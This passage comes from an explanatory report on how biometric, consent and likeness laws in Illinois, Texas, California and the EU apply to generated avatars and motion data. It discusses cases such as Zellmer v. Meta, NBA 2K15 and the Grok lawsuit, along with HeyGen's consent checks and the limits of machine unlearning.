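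| Cartoon avatar | Probably not | Probably not | No | Unlikely |

Suppose the platform starts comparing newcomers' faces and walks with those of banned users. In California, both the face scans and the recorded walks become biometric information, and the sensitive-data clause also applies. In the EU, the comparison falls under the Article 9 prohibition. Texas's AI exemption no longer covers the face scans. But the Illinois and Texas statutes still don't cover the recorded walks, however accurately the platform can recognise people by them, because neither lists gait.

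The skeleton is harder to classify if it includes the fingers. Both state lists include hand geometry, which would ordinarily mean the proportions of a hand. Joint rotations describe only how the hand is bent, but software that also records the length of each finger bone measures something close to hand geometry. A plaintiff could argue that hand tracking in a headset does this continuously.

Body-shape measurements are closer to the height and weight that Illinois law excludes. They also tend to narrow the list of possible people without identifying one person. The most useful body measurements in the Beat Saber study would, on average, leave about 14 candidates among its players. That is probably not enough under a test that requires unique identification, although adding a postcode or a usual playing time might single out one person.

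A lifelike avatar would be harder to classify than the cartoon. Sorrentino and López-Guzmán point out that protection in Illinois would depend on whether a court compares an avatar to a photograph or to a scan of face geometry. A 3D avatar resembles both, since users see a picture and the file contains a facial surface that software could measure.

They argue that the law should treat an avatar as biometric data if it closely resembles its user or if a company generated it from biometric data. This would extend current EU law, which requires specific technical processing. Their concern is technically reasonable, because HeyGen's generated video came close to real footage in face comparison, and someone could probably use face recognition to identify the person behind a lifelike avatar. The template made in that search would be biometric data even if the avatar was not. Their second condition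 seems too broad, because it would also cover a cartoon that kept only the hair colour from a selfie.

### Personal data that is not biometric

The teacher has rights over all five items in the EU, whether or not any of them is biometric. The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural person". The skeleton, the shape numbers and the cartoon are personal data because the platform knows whose account holds them, so it needs a legal basis for processing them. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A platform that recorded her walk to animate an avatar could not freely reuse the recording to target advertising.

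Removing her name from the files would not necessarily change this. Sorrentino and López-Guzmán note that skin colour, a tattoo or body size can identify someone within a small group, and a dance class is a small group. The flatmate in the background of the video may be identifiable in the same way.

Article 9 also protects some data whether or not it is biometric, including health data and data revealing ethnic origin. An avatar's skin tone or wheelchair may disclose this information directly, and software may infer it from movement, though the disability predictions described earlier were weak. Even if a platform's motion data isn't biometric, the platform can still be processing health data if it uses the movements to infer an illness.

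Showing an avatar in public does not give everyone permission to analyse it. In *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not authorise a social network to process other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, for personalised advertising. Sorrentino and López-Guzmán extend this reasoning by analogy to face geometry inferred from an avatar. That seems a fair reading of the principle, though the case did not involve biometric data.

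BIPA has no equivalent fallback, so its consent and deletion duties don't apply to data outside its two definitions. This is a large part of why American lawsuits focus so heavily on whether a string of numbers is a scan of face geometry.

### Whether rendering a person counts as identifying them

Companies that generate avatars can argue that biometric law shouldn't apply to them, based on three premises: biometric laws regulate identification, an avatar generator measures a face or body to draw it without needing to identify the person, and the resulting numbers couldn't identify the person anyway. Meta relies on something close to the second premise when it tells AutoGen users that it does not use their facial data to identify them.

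The most relevant decision on the first premise is the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found each face in a photograph, cropped, centred and scaled it, and turned it into a string of numbers called a face signature. To suggest a name, it then compared the signature with stored face templates of the uploader's friends who had enabled face recognition. Facebook deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

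The trial judge had ruled that BIPA could not protect non-users, because Facebook had no practical way to get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that BIPA requires consent for "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, so it protects people who have no relationship with the company. On that reading, the teacher's flatmate has the same protection as the teacher.

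Zellmer lost on a different point, his argument that any scan on the statutory list is a biometric identifier, whether or not it can identify anyone. The judges thought this reading made the word "identifier" redundant. In their view, a scan must be on the list and also be able to identify a person, so a scan of face geometry that cannot identify anyone falls outside the Act.

The judges then found that face signatures could not identify non-users. A Facebook product manager had stated that the signatures contained no geometric information about the face and that nobody could reverse-engineer them. Zellmer responded with evidence that the signatures could predict age and sex. The judges replied that knowing someone's sex only narrows the possibilities to about half the population, and that the software had predicted Zellmer's sex incorrectly.

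The Ninth Circuit reads BIPA as covering only data that can identify someone, whether or not the company uses it that way. The judges relied on *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), in which Apple argued that the face scans in its Photos app were not biometric identifiers because it did not use them to identify anyone. The court in that case refused to dismiss the claim because the scans could identify people. (A higher court later vacated the judgment on other grounds.) An avatar company in Illinois would therefore need to show that its data cannot identify people, since a promise to use the data only to draw them would help little.

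The finding about face signatures offers avatar companies only limited reassurance. Facebook used the same kind of signature to help suggest the names of people in photographs when they were users with face recognition enabled. It seems to have been unable to identify Zellmer because it had no template of him for comparison. If so, a company's ability to identify someone depends partly on what other data it holds. An avatar platform usually has an account for the depicted person, and often has earlier recordings of them.

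The decision also has limited authority. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that the Ninth Circuit is not usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that other courts could distinguish the case, creating a conflict for a higher court to settle. The judges based their conclusion on the evidence before them and did not decide whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

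Later rulings suggest that whether data can identify a person will often be in dispute. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to throw out a suit over voiceprints that Meta allegedly collected from Messenger users (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle*, 2026). According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained the plaintiff's voice in a form that could identify her. The same month, another federal judge let an Illinois class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go forward (Bilyk, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*, 2026).

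The second premise, that the generator does not need to identify anyone, matters most where the legal test depends on the purpose of the processing. The premise is true of fitting a body model and drawing the result, but a company may identify people elsewhere in the same service. HeyGen, for example, requires verification from the depicted person before it makes a custom avatar. If a company does this by comparing faces, that step is biometric processing in the EU, because the GDPR definition includes data that "confirm" an identity. The company would then have to assess verification and animation separately, even if both start from the same video.

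Texas has gone furthest in writing the distinction between rendering and identifying into law. Its AI exemption seems to fit an avatar generator quite well, since drawing someone does not uniquely identify them. But the exemption lists training, processing and storage, and does not mention capture, which is the act that requires notice and consent. It is therefore debatable whether the exemption covers a customer's selfie or only data used to develop the model. If a company captures a face scan to train an AI system and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the statute's storage and deletion rules and its penalties then apply.

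The third premise, that the numbers cannot identify anyone, is the weakest for motion data. In the Beat Saber study, a classifier could usually pick the right player from a fixed list of tens of thousands. A platform that stores labelled recordings of its regular users has the kind of reference data such a classifier needs, so it would have trouble arguing that its motion data does not "allow" unique identification in the GDPR's sense. A stranger with one short clip and nothing to compare it with is closer to Facebook's position with Zellmer.

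This evidence hardly matters in Illinois and Texas, because their laws have the narrowest lists of biometric identifiers and leave out body movement. An expert witness could use the largest study on identifying people by their movement against a platform in Europe, but in Illinois it would at most support a comparison with face or hand data.

For faces, the third premise depends on what the software extracts. The signature in *Zellmer* contained no geometry and existed for a fraction of a second. AutoGen's facial points record positions on the face, and Meta may hold them for days. This looks more like a scan of face geometry, although a set of points that suits a cartoon might be too coarse to single anyone out. Meta's AutoGen privacy notice for US users excludes Illinois and Texas, the two states here with closed lists that include face geometry. The notice gives no reason, so the exclusion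 suggests that Meta sees a difference in legal risk but is not an admission that the data is biometric. The notice is undated and may be older than the Texas exemption.

### The Grok and Meta lawsuits

Courts have had few chances to rule directly on rendering. An earlier suit over face scans in the basketball game NBA 2K15 was decided on the question of harm. In October 2026, an Illinois resident named Cesar Padilla sued over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026), Padilla alleges that he uploaded selfies and asked for new images of himself, including a professional headshot, and that Grok collected and kept faceprints without written consent. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes the case as a proposed class action in an Illinois federal court on behalf of people who uploaded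 face photos to generate edited images.

These are allegations, and news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no ruling on them. If the case gets past its early stages, it could test the rendering argument directly, because Padilla wanted pictures and did not ask Grok to recognise anyone. The *Zellmer* decision does not bind a court in Illinois, but if the judge follows it, much will depend on whether Grok processes a selfie's pixels without producing a separate description of the face, or produces a template that could be matched with others. How long the company keeps the result could also matter.

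In a separate proposed class action in Illinois, the plaintiffs allege that Meta illegally harvested the facial data of Facebook and Instagram users to train AI models. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the case. No decision had been reported as of early December 2026.

Meta first argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photographs. This is hard to prove for anyone whose photographs are in a training set, since people outside the company can rarely see what the set contains. It would be much easier for someone who uploaded a selfie to make an avatar, because they know which picture they supplied and which avatar they received.

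The second ground is that Meta is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law, and their affiliates. If the judge accepts that the exemption covers all of Meta, the company's avatar products would presumably be exempt too, and nobody would need to decide whether facial points can identify a person. The corresponding Texas exemption covers only voiceprint data that a financial institution or its affiliate retains.

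Neither of these reported defences depends on the difference between rendering and identifying, but that difference would matter more in claims reported in September 2026. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) covers a proposed class action alleging that Meta took millions of photographs without consent in connection with its AI smart glasses. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* covers a suit by two parents and their children over unreleased face-recognition software tied to the glasses. It is unclear whether either case is the one Meta has asked the Illinois judge to dismiss.

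Software that recognises passers-by through a pair of glasses would be meant to identify people, so a company could not defend it by saying that it only draws them. Under the Texas statute, a company could train an avatar generator on face scans and keep the AI exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it used the same scans in a system deployed to recognise particular people.

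## What counts as consent to an avatar, and how it is withdrawn

Companies covered by a biometric law usually need consent before they collect a person's biometric data. Consent also matters where those laws don't apply, because performers' contracts and platforms' rules depend on it. Valid consent has several parts, and an avatar company can meet some but not others.

To consent, the depicted person needs to know what the company will make and who will use it. She must be free to refuse without losing something unrelated, such as her job. She agrees to a specific purpose, and the company has to ask again for any new purpose. The company also needs proof that the person who agreed is the person in the recording, and she needs a way to withdraw. The GDPR requires all of these in some form. Illinois law has detailed rules on information and written proof, but it lets employers make consent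 a condition of employment and has no rule on withdrawal.

When the dance teacher presses "create my avatar", she could be agreeing to as many as five things.

| Permission | What it allows | If she refuses only this |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera records her body, face and room | There is no avatar |
| Generation | Software measures her and builds a figure, guessing the parts it didn't see | The platform holds an ordinary video |
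| Display | Other users see the avatar and may record it | She can still use it in private |
| Training | The company uses her recording to improve a model that serves everyone | Her avatar works as before |
| Animation by others | A colleague, an employer or a program makes the figure move and speak | Only she can drive it |

Making the avatar requires only capture and generation. If she agrees to all five by clicking a single button, that shows she wanted an avatar, but it is poor evidence that she wanted her data to train a commercial model or wanted her studio to make the avatar say things she never said.

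### Consent duties in Illinois and the EU

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to obtain a written release from a person, or their legally authorised representative, before collecting the person's biometric data. The company must also tell the person in writing beforehand that it is collecting or storing the data, and state the specific purpose and how long it will keep and use the data. The law firm Benesch notes that courts had avoided deciding whether the Act's original wording required ink on paper. An August 2024 amendment settled this by accepting electronic signatures, including a "sound, symbol, or process" that someone adopts with the intent to sign.

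Sharing the data with someone else generally requires separate consent. Selling or otherwise profiting from it is illegal even if the person agrees. A company that breaks these rules negligently owes $1,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, and the fixed sum rises to $5,000 for intentional or reckless violations. Since the 2024 amendment, repeated collection from one person by the same method counts as a single violation, so a company doesn't owe more each time its headset scans the same person's face.

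The Act gives people no right to withdraw consent. Its closest provision requires a company to destroy the data once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A user who deletes her avatar could reasonably argue that the purpose has ended.

The GDPR does not always require consent, which is only one of its six legal bases for processing personal data. Smith, Molka-Danielsen and colleagues, in *The challenges of consent in a decentralised metaverse*, complain that companies bury the legal basis in terms and conditions that users accept without reading. The complaint is fair, but under the GDPR, accepting a contract is not the same as giving consent. A contract justifies only the processing that the service needs. A platform that just animates the teacher could probably rely on its contract with her, but it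 would normally need her explicit consent to verify her by comparing her face with a stored template.

Where a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires it to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the company must be able to show that the person consented. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. According to Smith and colleagues, the French data protection authority fined Google in 2019 after finding that its users' consent was not informed, specific or unambiguous.

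### The face scan in NBA 2K15

The MyPlayer feature in the basketball games NBA 2K15 and NBA 2K16 put the user's own face on a virtual athlete. The scan took about 15 minutes, Judge Koeltl (2017) wrote in *Santana et al v. Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc*. Users held their faces 6 to 12 inches from the camera and slowly turned their heads 30 degrees to each side, according to the appeal ruling excerpted in *Privacy Plaintiffs Lack Standing Against NBA 2K15's Face-Scanning Technology* on Eric Goldman's blog.

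Before the scan, NBA 2K15 displayed a short notice that other players would see the face scan and might record it. By proceeding, users agreed to this and to "other uses pursuant to the End User License Agreement", which they could read at a web address. Ricardo Vigil, who had bought the game, and his sister Vanessa, who played his copy, accepted the notice and scanned their faces. They then sued the publisher, Take-Two, under BIPA.

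The plaintiffs alleged that Take-Two had not properly informed them of the collection, its purpose or its length, had published no schedule for destroying the scans, and had never obtained a written release from them. They also alleged that it kept the scans indefinitely, sent them unencrypted over the open internet and profited from them.

The notice was clearest about display, because it stated that strangers would see users' faces. The Vigils' lawyer accepted that their claims didn't rest on their choice to play online. The notice was weakest on purpose and storage. "Other uses" is hardly a specific purpose when users have to open a licence to find out what they are, and the notice didn't mention how long Take-Two would keep the scan or how to withdraw consent.

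Nobody needed MyPlayer to play basketball, but Ricardo alleged that he had bought the game partly for this feature and could not get a refund after opening it. If so, his choice was less free than it looks, because he saw the terms only after paying. As for proof of identity, the game let anyone scan a face, whether or not they owned a copy. The length of the scan gave some protection, because it is hard to film someone at close range for 15 minutes without their cooperation. Avatars made from a single photograph lack this protection.

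Koeltl dismissed the case in January 2017 because the Vigils lacked standing and had no claim under the Act. Standing requires a person suing in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury or to face a real risk of one. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal that November on standing alone. Its judges thought that any reasonable person would have known the process was a scan, and that the Vigils had not plausibly claimed they would have refused if Take-Two had told them more.

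The judges treated the missing storage period as a "bare procedural violation". The law firm Proskauer (2017) reports their reasoning that the Vigils hadn't alleged that Take-Two would fail to destroy the scans within the legal time limit. This is hard to reconcile with Koeltl's summary of the complaint, which includes an allegation of indefinite storage. The security claim was harder to dismiss, but the Vigils described only one harm, that they had become wary of similar technology, and the judges did not accept this as the right kind of risk.

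The ruling is weak support for copying Take-Two's notice. Proskauer reads it as accepting that the notice of the scan itself was adequate, but the outcome depended on standing, the order set no precedent, and the judges left the Vigils free to amend their complaint. A case like theirs would also probably get further in Illinois today because of two later rulings. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), over a 14-year-old's thumbprint taken for an amusement park pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue in state court over a violation of their BIPA rights without showing any further harm. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held that collecting biometric data without the required information and release is itself a concrete injury.

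### A face reused in the same game

The Vigils' scans were used in a basketball video game, as they expected, but the actor Erik Passoja agreed to a scan and then found his face somewhere he had not expected.

Passoja (2026), in *Current Law and the Metaverse*, describes being hired in 2014 for Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare to do performance capture, which records an actor's movement and face together. He played a Belgian geneticist, but the publisher, Activision, also put his face on a character in the player-versus-player mode, where users shoot at one another. He told KAZU (2025), a Californian radio station, that a friend rang after the game came out and said, "my son just shot you!" The friend also sent a screenshot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video game voice actors say ‘soul of the industry is on trial’* (2023).

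Passoja told LAist that he had earned a daily rate for the job and had not consented to the multiplayer use. He objects to violence done to his likeness and by it. He also says that Activision made more than $1 billion from the game while he received only scan and session fees. Yet he calls the reuse "completely legal" because it was technically part of the same project, a view no court has tested. If he is right, a contract can meet every formal requirement without mentioning the use that the person would have cared about most. Passoja now advocates asking performers separately about several kinds of use, including derivative works and intimate scenes.

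California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, limits broad grants of this kind. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause in a contract for someone's personal or professional services is unenforceable if it meets three conditions together:

- It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
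- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with clear terms in a signed document, nor a union whose agreement expressly addresses digital replicas.

A vague clause also remains valid if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. The law applies only to new performances recorded on or after January 1, 2025, and leaves the rest of the contract in force. It covers highly realistic replicas that people can readily identify, so it would not cover a cartoon of the dance teacher. It also would not cover the terms an ordinary user accepts when she makes an avatar for fun, because she isn't selling her services.

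Under AB 2602, a sweeping clause can still bind a performer who had a lawyer or a suitable union agreement, so Passoja overstates the law when he presents it as the end of contracts in which a company owns a performer forever. His own case would be uncertain under it. Activision could argue that a player-controlled character doesn't replace work he would have done in person, or that shooting scenes fit the nature of a war game.

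The relevant union agreement for many game actors is the Interactive Media Agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union. Members approved it in July 2025 with 95% in favor (Frankfurt Kurnit, *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*, 2025), after a strike that began a year earlier. It runs until October 2028.

The SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement requires consent to a replica to be in a separate document or a specifically signed rider, with a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) lists what the performer must be told beforehand, including the genre, the size of the role, and whether the content is violent or sexual or involves slurs. Consent lapses if the use stops matching the description. The company may not ask for consent to most uses in other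 games at the initial hiring, when refusing could lose the performer the job. The main exception is a planned franchise. Within 90 days of release, the company must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

These rules are much more demanding than AB 2602, but they might not have helped Passoja either. Frankfurt Kurnit describes visual replicas under the agreement as likenesses used to create new scripted cinematic content, and a character that players steer around a battlefield doesn't obviously qualify. Ordinary character animation and rigging (fitting a movable skeleton to a figure) don't require replica consent. An older payment for reusing a performance, called integration, covers a move from one game to another, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer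 Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), but Passoja's face stayed in the same game.

The consent rules apply only when the output is "objectively identifiable" as the performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the agreement doesn't define this phrase, so companies and the union may dispute its meaning. During bargaining, SAG-AFTRA objected that the employers' proposal for replicas made from outside material would protect a performer's voice and visual likeness but not someone recognisable only by their movement. This gap matters for performers whose gestures are better known than their faces, and the motion studies suggest that such recognition is possible.

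### Bystanders, children, employees and other people's photographs

*Zellmer* suggests that BIPA protects the teacher's flatmate, but he cannot consent to a recording he doesn't know about. A platform can reduce the problem by using the phone to crop out or blur bystanders before measuring anyone. If it uploads the whole video and runs the body model on everyone in it, the teacher's agreement does not cover the flatmate. In the EU, the platform might justify briefly handling his image under another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. That argument gets much weaker if the platform keeps his motion data or trains a model on it.

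A parent or other representative usually has to consent on a child's behalf. BIPA accepts a release from a legally authorised representative, and the complaint in *Rosenbach* was that the park had obtained no written consent from the boy's mother. In the EU, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's authorisation for children under 16, although member states can lower the age to 13. A parent who approves an avatar of a ten-year-old cannot know whether the child, at twenty, will want it to exist. The child's face and proportions will have changed by then, so strangers may not recognise them from the avatar, but former classmates may. It therefore seems sensible to give such avatars an expiry date or to ask for consent again when the child comes of age.

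Illinois and the EU differ most sharply over employees. BIPA's definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". The dance studio could therefore tell the teacher to accept a face scan or leave, provided it gave her the required information. The European Data Protection Board considers employees' consent unlikely to be free in most cases, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An EU employer would do better to find another legal basis or make the avatar optional, for instance by letting the teacher work in person for the same pay. Under California's law, the studio can ask for her consent, but if she had no lawyer or union, it may be unable to enforce a vague clause that lets her avatar teach classes in her place.

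Uploading someone else's photograph is the easiest way around all of these rules. Several current systems need only one picture, and platforms often ask the uploader to tick a box confirming that they have permission. The platform can then blame the uploader if that is false, but the ticked box is not consent from the person in the picture. Where BIPA applies, the release has to come from that person or their representative. In the EU, someone who makes an avatar for purely personal use may be exempt from the GDPR, but the company that supplies the tool is not. To obtain valid consent, the company has to reach the depicted person directly.

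### What HeyGen's consent video can prove

HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video* requires the depicted person to record a live consent statement for every avatar made from video footage. They read a set text exactly as written, in under 30 seconds, through a webcam or phone. Some texts include a code to read aloud. If a customer is making an avatar of someone else, that person can scan a QR code and record the statement on their own phone from anywhere. The statement must be submitted at the same time as the footage.

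HeyGen rejects a submission if the speaker is not the person in the footage or if the video shows a screen playing the consent statement. Comparing the two faces should stop a customer from reading the statement for an absent colleague. If HeyGen changes the code for each submission, an old recording is useless.

An accepted video is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that someone with the right face spoke the words at about the time the company received the footage. Generators can now animate a portrait in real time, and an impostor could try feeding the result into the webcam software instead of filming a screen. HeyGen's instructions do not include figures for how often the check accepts impostors or rejects honest users.

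Even a perfect match would not establish most of the other parts of consent. The video can't show whether a manager is standing behind the phone, pressuring the speaker. A recited paragraph also doesn't prove that the speaker knew who would write the avatar's scripts, or for how long. If the text named each use, the video could serve as a record of specific consent, but a general permission to create an avatar would be much weaker evidence. In Illinois, a spoken statement might even count as an electronic signature.

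Enterprise customers can instead upload the statement as an ordinary file, which removes the live step for the accounts most likely to belong to employers. The requirement also covers only avatars made from video, so as written it doesn't apply to avatars made from a stranger's photograph.

### The Shared Consent Framework

A consent video records one decision at one moment, but the data then passes through many systems. Smith and colleagues propose a Shared Consent Framework that follows the data. In their version, the service first obtains permission to capture the data. Second, it captures the data through a headset, phone or laptop. Third, it packages the data with the person's identity and sends it to storage that the person can monitor. Fourth, it encrypts the data and extracts features from it. Fifth, it uses these features to deliver something, such as personalised training.

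The only trial was in a project to retrain workers as machinists, which three of the four authors had led. The software analysed trainees' voices for signs of emotion and adapted the lessons in response. Trainees gave permission when they opened an account and could oversee how the service used and shared their data. Smith and colleagues call this a form of validation, but it is closer to a worked example, because they don't report how many trainees understood the permissions, whether anyone refused or withdrew, or how the results compared with those from an ordinary consent form. The trial used voices, so it provides no evidence about faces, body scans or avatars that other people control.

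The project also sent voice data to cloud storage, contrary to the framework's critical principle that data stay on the user's device unless the user agrees to share selected parts. The five stages don't include withdrawal, which appears only among later proposals, such as a switch that lets someone pause data collection during a sensitive moment in a meditation session. Another proposal is to keep consent histories in blockchain logs that nobody can alter. This would help prove what someone agreed to, but a permanent record tied to a person is hard to reconcile with a right to erasure.

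Smith and colleagues expect that consent frameworks will become unnecessary once consumers have fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. They may be right where the concern is snooping by the company that runs the service. But an avatar has to be visible to be useful, so encryption doesn't address how others display or animate it. Encrypting the teacher's body data wouldn't settle whether her studio may make the avatar speak.

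### Withdrawing from recordings, templates and exported copies

Suppose the teacher leaves her studio, withdraws her consent and asks the platform to remove her. In the EU, the platform must erase the personal data it was processing on the basis of that consent, unless another legal ground applies. The original video is the easiest to erase because the platform can find it under her account and delete it, along with any backups.

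The poses and face template extracted from the video need to be deleted separately, because the poses can still animate a figure and the template can still be used to recognise her after the last photograph is gone. If the platform trained a classifier to recognise its users' movements, the classifier may also contain a category for her. Deleting the avatar from her profile page removes neither the extracted data nor that category.

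HeyGen's system derives several kinds of data from a person. According to *Avatar V*, the encoded reference includes the video tokens and two embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the person's identity and expression. The voice-cloning system extracts another embedding of the speaker, and an image engine makes new pictures of the person in other settings. HeyGen promises that depicted people can ask it to remove their likeness at any time, but *Avatar V* doesn't specify which of these a removal covers or how long it takes.

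The platform can disable an avatar that it hosts so that nobody can make new videos with it, but it usually cannot delete exported copies, such as a video on a student's laptop or an avatar file that the studio has moved to another virtual world. The GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to tell those who received it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Such notices help with known business partners but do very little about strangers who recorded a screen.

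Performers face a similar limit in their contracts. Under the video game agreement, they can suspend consent to new replica material during a strike, as TRT World reports. But once a company has built a replica into a game to generate speech in real time, a strike doesn't entitle them to revoke their consent, according to Slator. Consent given in life also continues after death unless the performer limited it. During the negotiations, employers wanted performers to pay back part of their fee before suspending consent, and SAG-AFTRA objected that performers would have to pay to avoid being strike-breakers. The GDPR is stricter, because it doesn't treat consent as freely given if withdrawing it brings a penalty.

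### Deleting a person from a trained model

The effect of withdrawing consent depends largely on where the system stores the person's likeness. If a method trains a separate model for each person, as Choi's does, deleting every copy of that model removes the avatar. Removing one person from a shared model that the company fine-tuned on hundreds of customers is much harder, because each customer's data changed the same parameters and there is no separate file for that person to delete.

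A generator that uses a customer's video only as a reference, like HeyGen's, avoids this difficulty, so withdrawal is easier than with a shared model trained on customers' videos. If the company deletes the reference and everything it computed from it, the generator no longer has the material it needs to imitate the teacher. However, deletion does nothing for the people in the generator's training videos. The generator can also imitate the teacher again if anyone supplies a new video of her, so the consent check at upload is as important as deletion.

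Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models built with unlawful training data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face templates it had made without express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images collected for its face recognition system and the algorithms derived from them.

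Both cases involved systems that recognise people, and a broad failure to treat users fairly. Neither shows that one person's withdrawal would force the deletion of a general avatar generator. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepts that regulators can order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data, but expects them to choose proportionate measures. A regulator might well order a small company to delete a model trained on customers' data without their permission. For a generator built from millions of videos, it would probably choose a less severe measure.

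Machine unlearning is the main technical candidate. It tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. In *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (2024), Seo, Lee and colleagues tested this on a generator of 3D-consistent faces. From a single image of a person, their method finds the region of the model's internal space that produces that face, then adjusts the weights so that the region produces a different face, while trying to leave other faces unchanged. In their tests, the output no longer closely resembled the person, and the effect carried over to other images of the same person.

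This is encouraging for a person who wants the model to stop producing their face, but the company is redirecting the output, and traces of the training data may remain in the weights. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven published methods for erasing artistic styles, objects or people from image generators. They searched for new inputs that would bring the erased material back, and succeeded against all seven methods without changing the weights. The attacker needs example images of whatever was erased, but these are easy to get for a person with photographs online.

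Both studies used image generators, so they don't measure how well anyone could remove a person's gestures from a video model. Unlearning would also leave much of the danger in a system that uses references, because such a system is designed to copy people who weren't in its training data. To stop it from copying the teacher, the company would have to recognise her in new uploads and refuse them. That requires keeping a template of her face, which is biometric data under most of the laws above, so she may have to consent to the company processing that data to enforce her withdrawal.

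## What rights people have in their own likeness

Consent rules mostly bind companies that have dealt with the depicted person. Someone who finds an avatar of herself in a stranger's advertisement, or in a game she has never played, usually has to rely on a right in her likeness. Her likeness is the set of features by which other people recognise her. Four kinds of right might help her, which developed separately and rest on different views of whether a likeness is part of a person or something the person owns.

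### Privacy, publicity and personality rights

In 1902, New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters for Franklin Mills flour. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how the backlash led the state to prohibit the use of a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Roberson, who had no endorsements to sell, objected to strangers seeing her face on a flour poster. Privacy law protects people against this kind of personal injury, so nobody can sell the right, and it generally ends when the person dies.

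The right of publicity protects the commercial value of a person's identity. It comes from *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a 1953 dispute between two chewing-gum companies over photographs of baseball players. If the players had only a privacy right, their permission was just a promise not to sue, which a company could not enforce against a rival. A federal appeals court held that the players also had a "right of publicity", which they could license exclusively to one company.

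American publicity rights come from state law and vary widely. Rijo cites a count of 35 states that recognised the right by 2020. The right lasts 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma and potentially forever in Tennessee. California's statute covers the knowing use of a name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising. It provides for damages of $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use.

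Most of these states don't require the person to be famous, but an unknown person's likeness has a low market price, and $750 doesn't pay for much of a lawyer's time. California also makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which helps people with strong cases but discourages people with doubtful ones from suing. Class actions are more practical. In *Fraley v. Facebook*, users sued because Facebook had put their names and profile pictures in advertisements for things they had "liked". Facebook settled for $20 million in 2013, and users who filed claims received about $15 each.

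European personality rights treat a person's image as part of their dignity. A German law of 1907 requires consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays a person's picture, whether or not money is involved, with exceptions for matters such as news. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had failed to protect a newborn whom a clinic's photographer had photographed without the parents' consent, even though nobody had published the pictures. An American publicity claim would have been worth little in that case, because a baby has no commercial identity to exploit.

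Germans can license commercial uses of their image but cannot give up the underlying right. After a person dies, relatives control the use of their image for ten years. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Marlene Dietrich's daughter claim damages for merchandise that used her mother's name and image, so the commercial part of the right can pass to heirs.

Denmark has proposed a right that resembles copyright but protects a person's features rather than a creative work. The terms in the table come from the Danish culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which the government notified to the European Commission and later followed with a bill.

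| Right | Who holds it | What use it covers | Sale and inheritance | Non-celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (New York) | The living person | Advertising and trade | Neither | Protected, but awards are often small |
| Publicity (US states) | The person, and in many states their heirs | Commercial use of identity | Licensable, and often saleable and inheritable | Usually protected, but damages depend on market value |
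| Personality (Germany) | The person, then relatives | Distributing or displaying a picture, for money or not | Licensable, and the commercial part is inheritable | Protected, mainly by stopping publication |
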